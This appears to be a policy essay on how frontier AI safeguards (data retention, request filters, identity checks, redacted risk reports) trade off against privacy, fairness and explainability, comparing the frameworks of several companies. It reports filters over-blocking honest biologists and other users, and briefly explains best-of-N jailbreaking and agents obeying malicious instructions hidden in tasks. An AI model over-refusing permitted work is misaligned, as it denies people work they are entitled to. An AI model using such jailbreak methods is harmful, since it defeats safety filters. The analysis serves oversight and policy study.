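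The AI RMF is voluntary, but its wording can have legal effects. Colorado's original law offered a defense to companies that followed the framework, though GLACIS notes that the new law does not. Texas offers a defense to a company that discovers a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar standard. If NIST removed fairness from its documents, a company could qualify for such a defense with less work on bias.

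NIST has continued to work on at least one other characteristic. According to the project's page, in July 2026 it published draft guidance and templates for the documents that developers publish about their AI, and it invited comments until mid-September. Better templates could make two developers' tests easier to compare, but no company would have to use them.

### National institutes for frontier AI

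NIST also houses the US government's center for testing frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is now called CAISSI because Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

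The change of vocabulary has had little legal effect so far. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers the same systems as the existing definition of AI in federal law, and that agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. NIST renamed its main AI page *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

The center's work is much closer to a frontier framework than to the AI RMF. It studies how people could misuse advanced models and investigates incidents involving AI agents. In September 2025, it compared models from DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims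 favored by the Chinese Communist Party. The center can evidently test a model for bias when the government considers the bias a threat to national security. The same staff could compare the scores a model gives to matched résumés, which would take less expertise than testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, but the government has not made that part of their job.

Britain made a similar choice more openly. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted it to study the most serious risks, including the use of AI in weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

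That list includes harms smaller than catastrophes. The British government gave the institute a joint team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse, including fraud and abusive images, though a single case of either would never meet a frontier framework's definition of severe harm. The government chose these subjects because they involve crime and security, not because of the number of victims. An institute can therefore work on smaller harms alongside epidemics without losing its technical focus, and the decision to exclude bias was political.

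Other British laws and regulators can deal with bias. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by employers and landlords, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces privacy law. In November 2024, after auditing companies that make AI recruitment tools, the office reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. However, the audits covered finished recruitment tools, so they didn't address employers that now paste résumés into a general-purpose chatbot.

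## Do safeguards against catastrophe help or harm the other characteristics?

Safeguards against catastrophe both help and harm the other characteristics. A developer that stops hackers from misusing its model also protects the people whose data the hackers would have stolen. But safeguards also lead developers to keep some conversations they used to delete, ask security researchers for a passport and a selfie, and block some harmless questions from biologists. In 2026 Anthropic reduced two of these burdens within months of introducing them, which suggests it could have avoided part of them from the start.

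### What NIST asks organizations to weigh

NIST expects its seven characteristics to conflict. Making a system easier to interpret can reduce privacy, and the most accurate system may be hard to interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect fairness. Suppose a hospital has records of only 40 patients from a minority group and adds random noise to the records to hide the patients' identities. The noise might also hide how a disease affects that group, so a diagnostic tool trained on the records would be less accurate for them.

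A hospital can measure how much accuracy it loses for a given amount of privacy, but NIST offers no formula for deciding whether the exchange is worthwhile. It says the answer depends on the values at stake, and asks organizations to resolve such conflicts in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". It also wants them to consider costs and benefits, and to hear from a broad range of interested parties, before they use a system.

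A developer that followed this advice when adding a safeguard would find out who the safeguard would disadvantage, ask those people how it would affect them, and explain publicly why the protection justifies those disadvantages.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Anthropic had agreed with some businesses not to keep their prompts or the model's answers, an arrangement called "zero data retention". Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) ended this for its most capable models on 9 June. Anthropic now keeps conversations with those models for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's cloud service. The models include Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for general use.

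The change affected organizations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, often because they handle medical, legal or financial records. It didn't affect people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. If a filter catches each version 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A system that keeps no record of messages after checking them can't detect that these attempts are related.

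By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These limits are sensible, but many of the people described in the data are not Anthropic's customers. If a doctor pastes in the records of a patient who has swallowed poison, the patient hasn't agreed to any of this. Previously, Anthropic would have kept no copy. Now it keeps one for a month, and perhaps longer, because a conversation about poison could plausibly trigger an automated flag.

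Monitoring can also protect privacy. Anthropic looks for data extortion, in which criminals steal records and threaten to publish them. If monitoring stopped one gang from publishing 100,000 patients' records, it might well protect more privacy than it took away. Nobody can judge whether it does so overall without knowing how many such attacks it stops.

### Letting customers hold the data

OpenAI announced a different approach in August. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible business customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers store their own conversations, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. Automated software looks for patterns across the conversations and tells OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's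 staff can't read a conversation even after the software flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it. (Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them.)

Outsiders could not check this when OpenAI announced it because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported, the company had not yet published the technical details. But by November, OpenAI was relying on the system for GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialized security models. OpenAI requires customers who use that model with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing first.

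Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had told the company that they had difficulty using models that required data retention. Under the plan, they can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts and have their own employees review whatever the software flags.

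| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can review a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | The customer's staff |

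Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the fall. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible organizations to use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work. The filters that check each message still apply, but Anthropic has given up part of its ability to spot attacks spread over many messages. It evidently decided that, for customers it trusts, the extra protection wasn't worth the loss of privacy for now. NIST has this kind of weighing in mind, though Anthropic did it after the rule took effect.

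The customers who gained most from it were well placed to complain. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers. A self-employed therapist who uses Fable to write up her notes therefore gets less privacy than a bank, although her clients' secrets may be just as sensitive.

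### How a good filter blocks thousands of honest users

Developers also use filters that check each request for signs of danger. When one of Fable's filters detects a risky question about biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, it can pass the question to a less capable model. The user usually still gets an answer, but not from the model she chose.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said in June that this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions in which the filter was right, so it isn't an error rate. An August update to the filter provides better evidence. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs reports that it reduced the number of biology questions diverted by roughly 85%. If people asked similar questions before and after the update, Anthropic had been diverting nearly seven biology questions for every one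 it later thought necessary to divert.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* explains that Anthropic rewrote, with expert advice, the rules separating allowed questions from risky ones, then retrained the filter on the new rules. Anthropic kept a safety margin that still blocks some low-risk questions.

Even an accurate filter blocks many honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 100 want to build a biological weapon. A filter catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 honest users. More than 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. If the company cut that 1% to 0.1%, the filter would still block about 1,000 honest users to stop the same 95 attackers.

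The errors would also probably fall unevenly, since people who never ask about viruses will rarely trigger a filter for that topic. Suppose 20,000 of the users are biologists and they account for 80% of the errors.

| Group | Users | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Honest biologists | 20,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Other honest users | 979,900 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

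An overall error rate of 1% would hide the fact that the filter blocks two out of five biologists.

The filter could still be worth having. If each attacker had a one in a million chance of killing a million people, blocking 95 of them would save 95 lives on average. That probably outweighs the inconvenience to 10,000 people who get a weaker model's answer. But some of those people may be developing vaccines, and delaying their work could also lead to deaths. A company that counted only the attackers it stopped would miss those deaths.

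### Who gets blocked

Developers acknowledge that their filters affect some professions more than others. After its August update, Anthropic wrote that Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. As a result, Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

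Overall figures such as "under 5% of sessions" can't show whether the filters make more mistakes in some languages than in others. A filter that learned mostly from English examples might block a harmless question in Bengali about storing vaccines, or miss a dangerous one. Developers could test for wrongly blocked questions by translating a few thousand harmless ones into several languages, counting how many the filter blocks in each, and publishing the results. This would be similar to giving a model matched résumés to check for bias.

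Both companies let professionals bypass the filters if they can prove who they are. These programs make the filters fairer to honest experts but require those experts to give up some privacy. They also exclude people who can't meet the conditions.

### Passports, selfies and security keys

For cybersecurity work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software. They need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations can apply for the second level, which lets them look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission, or for the third, which covers tests of critical systems such as power grids.

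Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program unless their organization has an exemption. This can override the privacy settings of other companies' products. *Cyber Safeguards*, from the maker of the programming tool Cursor, warns that the company can't honor its customers' retention policies when they use Claude models through the program.

An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises not to use them to train models and says it decides how long Persona keeps them, but it gives no number of days. It does give one for conversations, which it normally deletes after 30 days. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, in The Next Web, reports that Persona's system turns the selfie into a template of the person's facial geometry. The images may therefore be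 more sensitive than conversations, because people can't change their faces if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

OpenAI's equivalent program is called Daybreak. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid account and verify their identity, which includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires them to sign in with a physical security key. That requirement reduces their privacy very little and makes their accounts much harder to steal, so this safeguard against catastrophe also improves ordinary security.

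These checks make it hard for independent experts to get the most useful access. Neither company accepts individual applications for the access level that covers authorized attacks. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can apply to Anthropic, but it must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognized certificates. For biology research, OpenAI asks applicants to prove that they belong to an organization and that their research fits its mission. A retired virologist working alone would have trouble meeting that condition, even with good reasons for wanting access.

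Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and when it introduced a model for biology research in April, it limited access to qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Anthropic said in October that it considers an organization's legal environment, including the risk that the organization could be forced to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

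This caution is reasonable, because a government could order a local security firm to use a model against dissidents. But it may also leave a hospital in such a country with a weaker defense against hackers because of laws the hospital didn't write. The two companies are using nationality and affiliation as rough evidence of danger.

### Applicants who never learn why

Someone who fails OpenAI's identity check may not learn the reason. The company tells applicants that its support staff can't override a final decision or give details of the checks behind it. It may have good reason for this secrecy, since a full explanation could show criminals how to pass. But much like the tenant whom a landlord's software turned down, an honest applicant who is rejected knows the result and can't correct the mistake that may have caused it.

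Verification errors do happen. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes passing the check, using Daybreak for a day and then losing access without explanation. OpenAI has since apologized for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' access. It asked them to reapply but didn't promise to restore their access. Anthropic offers a help form to people who fail its identity check, and organizations or individuals it turns down for the cyber program can reapply after seven days.

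### Why companies redact their risk reports

A developer that published everything it knew about its model's dangers would help people misuse the model. For example, if testers found a series of questions that led a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, publishing the questions would be reckless. Anthropic therefore allows itself to redact its Risk Reports for public safety. It may also redact them to comply with the law, protect people's privacy, or protect trade secrets and other confidential business information.

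Only some of these redactions are made to prevent catastrophe. Hiding the nerve-agent questions protects the public, but hiding how much a model cost to train mainly protects Anthropic from its competitors. The two purposes can overlap, because a detail that helps a rival build a more capable model may also lead to a dangerous one sooner. Readers can't easily tell which purpose matters more when the company has blacked out the evidence. Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason, but acknowledges that the reason will often be very general.

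Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. When Anthropic commissions a full review under its policy, it can redact the reviewers' version only where the law forbids disclosure or where it must protect its legal rights, not merely because a passage is sensitive. The reviewers then publish their view of whether the redactions in the public version fairly balance Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. They also report whether any redaction affects a point on which they disagree with the company.

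This external review comes closer to what NIST asks for than anything else in Anthropic's policy, because someone outside the company examines a conflict between two characteristics and explains the result in public. The reviewers can't reveal confidential information, so readers still have to trust their judgment, as they did when METR reviewed Anthropic's August report. But a reviewer with no financial interest in the company is easier to trust than the company itself.

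### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

Safeguards against catastrophe could improve explainability, because developers want to know what happens inside their models. Anthropic, for example, plans to use interpretability research, meaning the study of a model's inner workings, when it checks Claude for harmful tendencies.

These checks are meant to warn Anthropic, and they don't give the rejected tenant an explanation. She needs to know which facts lowered her score, whether they were correct and what would have changed the result. The screening company could find out without looking inside the model. It could remove the old eviction from her file, run the software again and tell her that her score would have risen from 590 to 680, above the landlord's minimum of 650. She would then know to dispute the eviction.

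If the score stayed the same without the eviction because the model was relying on her surname as a sign of her ethnicity, looking inside the model would be more useful. Its internal activity might reveal that it was using the surname, and the company could then test this by changing the name.

But an explanation for a tenant has to be more reliable than a warning for a safety team. If an inspection tool raises ten alarms and nine are false, the team can investigate all ten and still catch the real problem. If nine of ten tenants receive a false explanation, those nine will waste time disputing the wrong facts.

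Better tools for reading a model's internal activity could also reduce privacy. Suppose a model infers from a woman's messages that she is pregnant but does not mention it. Nobody would learn of the inference unless a tool translated it into text. If the company stored that text, a reviewer or a hacker could read it.

### Weighing the costs in advance

Developers have a strong reason to accept all these drawbacks, since the alternative may be to release nothing. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts at some highly complex biological tasks and that it wants as many people as possible to have the model's abilities as soon as possible. Filters let the company offer Fable to the general public, while it limits Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards, to approved users. Even if Fable diverts some of a biologist's questions, she is better off than she would be without access to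 it. OpenAI makes a similar argument for Daybreak, which lets it relax some safeguards for security experts without relaxing them for everybody.

This justifies having safeguards, but it doesn't show that a particular filter or retention rule is the best one available. Two safeguards can offer the same protection while one burdens honest users much more, and a company has to compare them to find out which does.

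Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes such a comparison in its main rules for managing these risks. OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to a model's abilities and how it releases the model. Before deployment, it must record why the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not have to record the burden its safeguards place on anyone else. A filter that blocked 40% of biologists would meet this standard as easily as one that blocked 4%, if both stopped the same attackers.

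Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh benefits against risks, so in principle a badly designed filter could count against a model, because the model does less good if vaccine researchers can't use it. But the company's policy doesn't call for estimating how many people the safeguards block or identifying whose data they expose. A report may also come out months after a new safeguard takes effect. European privacy law can require a company to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but it doesn't require the company to estimate how many vaccine researchers a filter will block.

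For now, complaints reveal many of the problems that an assessment could have found. Banks objected to the retention rule and within about three months had been promised a better arrangement. If Anthropic had asked them before June whether they could store the data themselves, it might have found the same solution before the rule took effect. It could also have asked biologists to try the filter on their ordinary questions before the filter began diverting those questions.

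## Can one framework cover both kinds of risk?

One framework can cover both catastrophes and harms such as discrimination, as NVIDIA's does. But NVIDIA has not published a level of harm that would require it to hold back a model. A company would probably do better to keep separate documents for the two kinds of risk and connect them, so that a serious privacy or fairness problem reaches the people who decide on releases. An easier option is to keep the frontier framework narrow and state who handles everything it leaves out.

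### A leak in one language

To see how these designs differ, suppose a company releases a chatbot that occasionally reveals real people's phone numbers and home addresses. A few weeks later, an outside researcher finds that this happens in 1 of every 10,000 answers to questions about people in most languages, but in 30 of every 10,000 in Swahili. If users ask a million such questions in Swahili each month, the chatbot reveals personal data 3,000 times, compared with 100 times at the usual rate. The cause is a filter that the company built mostly from English examples.

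The leak is a privacy problem, and it is also unfair because it mainly exposes people whose details appear in Swahili. It is far too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a company with similar rules could leave the model as it is.

| Design | Who handles the leak | What could hold back the next model |
|---|---|---|
| One broad framework | The staff who run the framework | Any harm for which the company has set a limit |
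| Separate documents under one risk process | The privacy team, then a body accountable for all risks | Any harm serious enough to reach that body |
| Narrow framework with a directory | The officer listed for privacy | Catastrophic risks, and other harms if the listed officers have the power |

### NVIDIA's single scale

NVIDIA is best known for its AI chips but also develops models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) explains how the company assesses them and lists four hazards that a frontier model might present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination".

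NVIDIA rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts, and the highest rating sets the model's initial risk level. Software for shops starts at level 1, software for healthcare at 3 and software for defense at 4. A frontier model starts at level 5, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do, and an independent committee must approve its detailed risk assessment. If NVIDIA tests the model for a well-defined use and technically restricts it to that use, it can lower the model to level 4, where the head of a business unit gives approval. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only have to record their test results. A simple résumé sorter might well fall into level 2, where NVIDIA puts text generation, since hiring isn't among the company's examples of riskier uses.

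For the detailed assessment, NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and the other four factors from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores highest if it is common, permanent, sudden, hidden and random. The formula doesn't include the number of victims or how badly each one suffers, which can produce odd results. The scores below use NVIDIA's scale, but the ratings are guesses.

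| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | 1 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 12 |
| Biased hiring software | 4 | 2 + 0.5 | 2 + 1 | 30 |
| The Swahili leak | 2 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 0.5 | 12 |

On these guesses, an epidemic scores the same as a leak of phone numbers and less than half as much as biased software. NVIDIA created the scale so that engineers could compare different kinds of risk and make trade-offs between them, but here it would mislead them. The company's committee would surely notice that an epidemic is worse.

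The leak also scores lower because it is concentrated in one language. NVIDIA gives a "localized" hazard 0.5 for predictability and a random one 2, so the same leak scattered unpredictably across languages would score 24 instead of 12. The lower score makes sense to an engineer because a localized fault is easier to find and fix, but the concentration also makes the leak unfair to Swahili speakers.

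NVIDIA isn't obliged to stop at any particular score. Simkin and colleagues write that the company has ways to pause development "when necessary" and can return to an earlier version of a model or, as a last resort, remove the model from the market. Engineering teams choose their own safeguards, with more oversight for riskier models. A serious or frequent hazard also prompts a new assessment, so the leak would probably get one. But NVIDIA offers many of its models for download, and withdrawing a model wouldn't delete the copies people already have.

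When NVIDIA wrote the framework in 2025, it said it was not developing frontier models. That may no longer be true. In March 2026, it announced a coalition with other AI companies to build open "frontier-level" models (NVIDIA, 2026), and it now uses the same phrase for its own Nemotron 3 Ultra. The committee's decisions may therefore matter much more than they did in 2025.

### Cohere's focus on particular uses

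Cohere sells language models to businesses. In its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, Cohere (2025) judges risks by how customers use a model. For example, when a personnel manager uses a model to summarize résumés, Cohere rates both the likelihood and severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It rates help with malware as potentially more severe but unlikely, because businesses usually control what their employees may do with company software. Cohere adds that the same model in a public chatbot would have a different risk profile.

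This method finds problems that a search for catastrophes would miss. Cohere recognizes that a model can harm people by refusing harmless requests, such as by declining more often to summarize résumés in languages other than English. It tests for harmful output in the languages its customers use, and it lists the disclosure of sensitive information among the risks after release. If one of those languages was Swahili, Cohere might have found the leak before the researcher did.

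Cohere sets no thresholds for abilities that could cause catastrophes. It argued in February 2025 that research on such risks was immature, and that studies of biological risk had not systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. It preferred to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". OpenAI has since concluded from tests that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so at least one catastrophic risk now fits Cohere's description.

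Cohere does have a firm rule for releases, its "bright line". A new model is ready if tests show that it is not significantly worse than the company's earlier models, and the chief scientist makes the final decision. The rule covers bias as well as security, which is more than most frontier frameworks cover. But it only stops models from getting worse, so a new model that leaked personal data in 30 of every 10,000 Swahili answers would pass if the previous model had leaked at the same rate.

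### How reviewers judged the two frameworks

Neither framework did well in outside reviews. Cohere came last in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, though it earned 25% for mentioning a role similar to a chief risk officer, and NVIDIA was outside the top three. In METR's comparison, neither company had capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. Of the two, only NVIDIA had conditions for halting development, though "when necessary" is fairly loose.

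These reviews show that the two companies promise little about catastrophic risks, but they don't show that broad frameworks are bad in general. Stelling and colleagues assessed the documents as policies for managing catastrophes, so even an excellent rule against biased résumé summaries would probably have earned Cohere few points. Both companies may have had less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to set such thresholds, because neither was building the most advanced models at the time.

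### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have produced a more complete version of the broad design. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models. Barrett also led the 2022 recommendations that NIST include catastrophic risks in the AI RMF.

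The profile connects fairness with catastrophe through "correlated bias", which affects many people or a large part of a group at once. Barrett and colleagues list it with weapons, manipulation and loss of control among the factors that could lead to "significant, severe, or catastrophic" harm. California's law would not count the 40,000 lost job offers in the earlier hiring example as a catastrophe, but under the Berkeley profile the developer would have to consider them because one model biased all the decisions.

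Barrett and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of risk are less separate than they seem. Many small harms can add up to a severe one, and catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most, so preventing a catastrophe can also prevent an unfair outcome.

Developers who follow the profile evaluate all the areas of trustworthiness in the AI RMF, including privacy and fairness. They consider the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood, which NVIDIA's formula doesn't do. They set thresholds for unacceptable risk and recheck the most important steps before each major decision to develop or release a model. They also track risks that nobody can yet measure.

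For the Swahili leak, the profile includes NIST's advice to monitor a model's output periodically for personal data. It also assigns each task to the organization with much better information or more ability to act. Here that is the developer, since a business using the chatbot can't search the training data or retrain the model.

However, the profile is voluntary and sets no numerical limits. One company might decide that 3,000 disclosures a month were unacceptable and hold back its next model until it had fixed the problem. Another could follow the same steps and decide to release its model. For now, the profile mainly helps developers identify the right questions, though Barrett and colleagues say a future version may include a way to score severe harms.

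### Separate documents under one risk process

A company could instead keep its frontier framework, privacy policy and fairness rules as separate documents but manage them together. It would need a shared register of every risk its teams have found, one body accountable for all of them, and a rule for when a harm handled under one document should be escalated to another.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) describe most parts of this design in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, though they do not propose exactly this design. They compare the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices.

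The standards set out a procedure for finding risks, including effects on communities and vulnerable groups, while the companies mostly start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks. A shared register would follow the standards' procedure, so the company would record the leak once somebody found it, even if it had no existing category for such leaks.

The standards also make top management responsible for risk and have a separate body oversee how management handles it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies formally escalate serious cases and list their possible decisions in advance, such as going ahead, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. They also found useful practices in the frontier frameworks that general standards lack, such as early warning signs that lead to deeper tests, and they recommend combining the frameworks with the standards.

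Suppose the company's escalation rule covers any harm that people can't undo and that affects one group at least ten times as often as others. The Swahili leak would qualify, since a leaked address can't be made private again and the rate is 30 times the usual one. The privacy team would have to report it to the accountable body within, say, three days. That body could order the company to immediately block contact details in Swahili answers and to withhold the next model until the rate was below 2 in 10,000 in every language.

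The register would also alert the people working on catastrophic risks to problems that might affect their own safeguards. If the company's privacy filter works badly in Swahili because its engineers used mostly English examples, its filter for questions about biological weapons may have the same weakness. A privacy team working alone might fix its own filter without telling anyone else. With a shared register, the team responsible for the weapons filter could test it in Swahili the same week.

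The accountable body might have enough engineers to fix either the leak or a weakness in the cybersecurity safeguards this month, but not both. In their later paper on open problems, Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for such decisions, including multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people score each option on several criteria and give each criterion a weight. But these methods are largely untested for frontier AI, and someone still has to decide how much a Swahili speaker's privacy should weigh against a small chance of a major cyberattack.

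The same paper explains that AI laws and the rules of particular industries overlap, so setting up a single risk process is contentious. A hospital's chatbot, for example, may come under medical, privacy and AI rules at once. Separate documents make the overlap easier to manage, because privacy lawyers can update their rules without reopening the ones on biological weapons.

One body could probably oversee every serious risk at Anthropic or OpenAI, where frontier AI is the main business, but it could easily become a bottleneck at larger companies such as Google or Microsoft, which have many other products. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found little guidance on how companies with different structures should assign responsibility for frontier AI. A company might also be reluctant to keep a thorough register, since people who sue it could ask a court for the entries.

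### A narrow framework with a directory

The least disruptive design would leave the frontier framework as it is and add a directory. For each NIST characteristic the framework leaves out, the directory would list the document that covers it, the officer responsible and that officer's powers over a release.

Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* would be a natural place to start adding a directory of the rules and contacts for other risks. The framework concentrates on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Meta writes that it "complements" the company's work in other domains. An employee worried about biased software can learn from that sentence that Meta does other work, but not which rules apply or whom to contact.

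A single framework could cover fairness without defining a fair result for every use of a model. Raman, Shen and colleagues argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a technology with so many uses, but that it is possible to specify what developers and deployers must each do to promote fairness. The framework's entry for fairness could therefore list the tests the developer runs and the results it gives to businesses using the model.

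In the Swahili case, the researcher would know to contact the privacy officer. But that officer might have missed the leak for months by looking only at the average rate. If 1% of questions about people are in Swahili, the leak raises that rate from 1 to just 1.29 in 10,000. The fairness officer might have compared languages without checking for leaks of personal data. The directory would therefore need to name a lead for any harm that falls under two officers. It would also need to give that person the power to delay a release, or the next model could have the same fault.

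The directory would take little work to compile, and if Meta or any other company could not name an officer for fairness, the blank would show everyone that nobody was in charge of it. But a complete directory could look better than it is, because a company might list an officer for every characteristic and give none of them the staff or authority to do anything. The directory also wouldn't ensure that the weapons team heard about the weak Swahili filter.

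### Does breadth weaken the strictest commitments?

Some supporters of narrow frameworks worry that adding more harms would weaken the rules on catastrophes, because engineers would have less time for catastrophic risks and because a rule requiring a halt becomes hard to keep when it covers too many things.

Suppose a company halts a release whenever a test shows a dangerous result, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the company runs five independent tests, it has about a 10% chance of halting the release of a safe model. If it runs 200, the chance is about 98%. A company would not keep this rule for long. It would either raise every threshold, including those for weapons, until the alarms stopped, or replace the rule with a promise to stop "when necessary".

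This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a broad framework. A company can require a halt for a few severe results and a repair within 30 days for the rest. The EU's code of practice already sets different rules for different risks within one document.

Staying narrow doesn't keep commitments strict either. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026 without adding fairness or privacy to its policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies weakened commitments or made them less specific when revising their frameworks, often without a clear explanation. Competition seems a more likely cause than breadth, at least for Anthropic, which cited less careful rivals when explaining its change.

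Still, a company that manages all its risks together should protect its strictest rules from trade-offs. The accountable body could be allowed to add reasons for withholding a model, such as the Swahili leak, but not to excuse a missed safeguard against biological weapons because the model did well on privacy.
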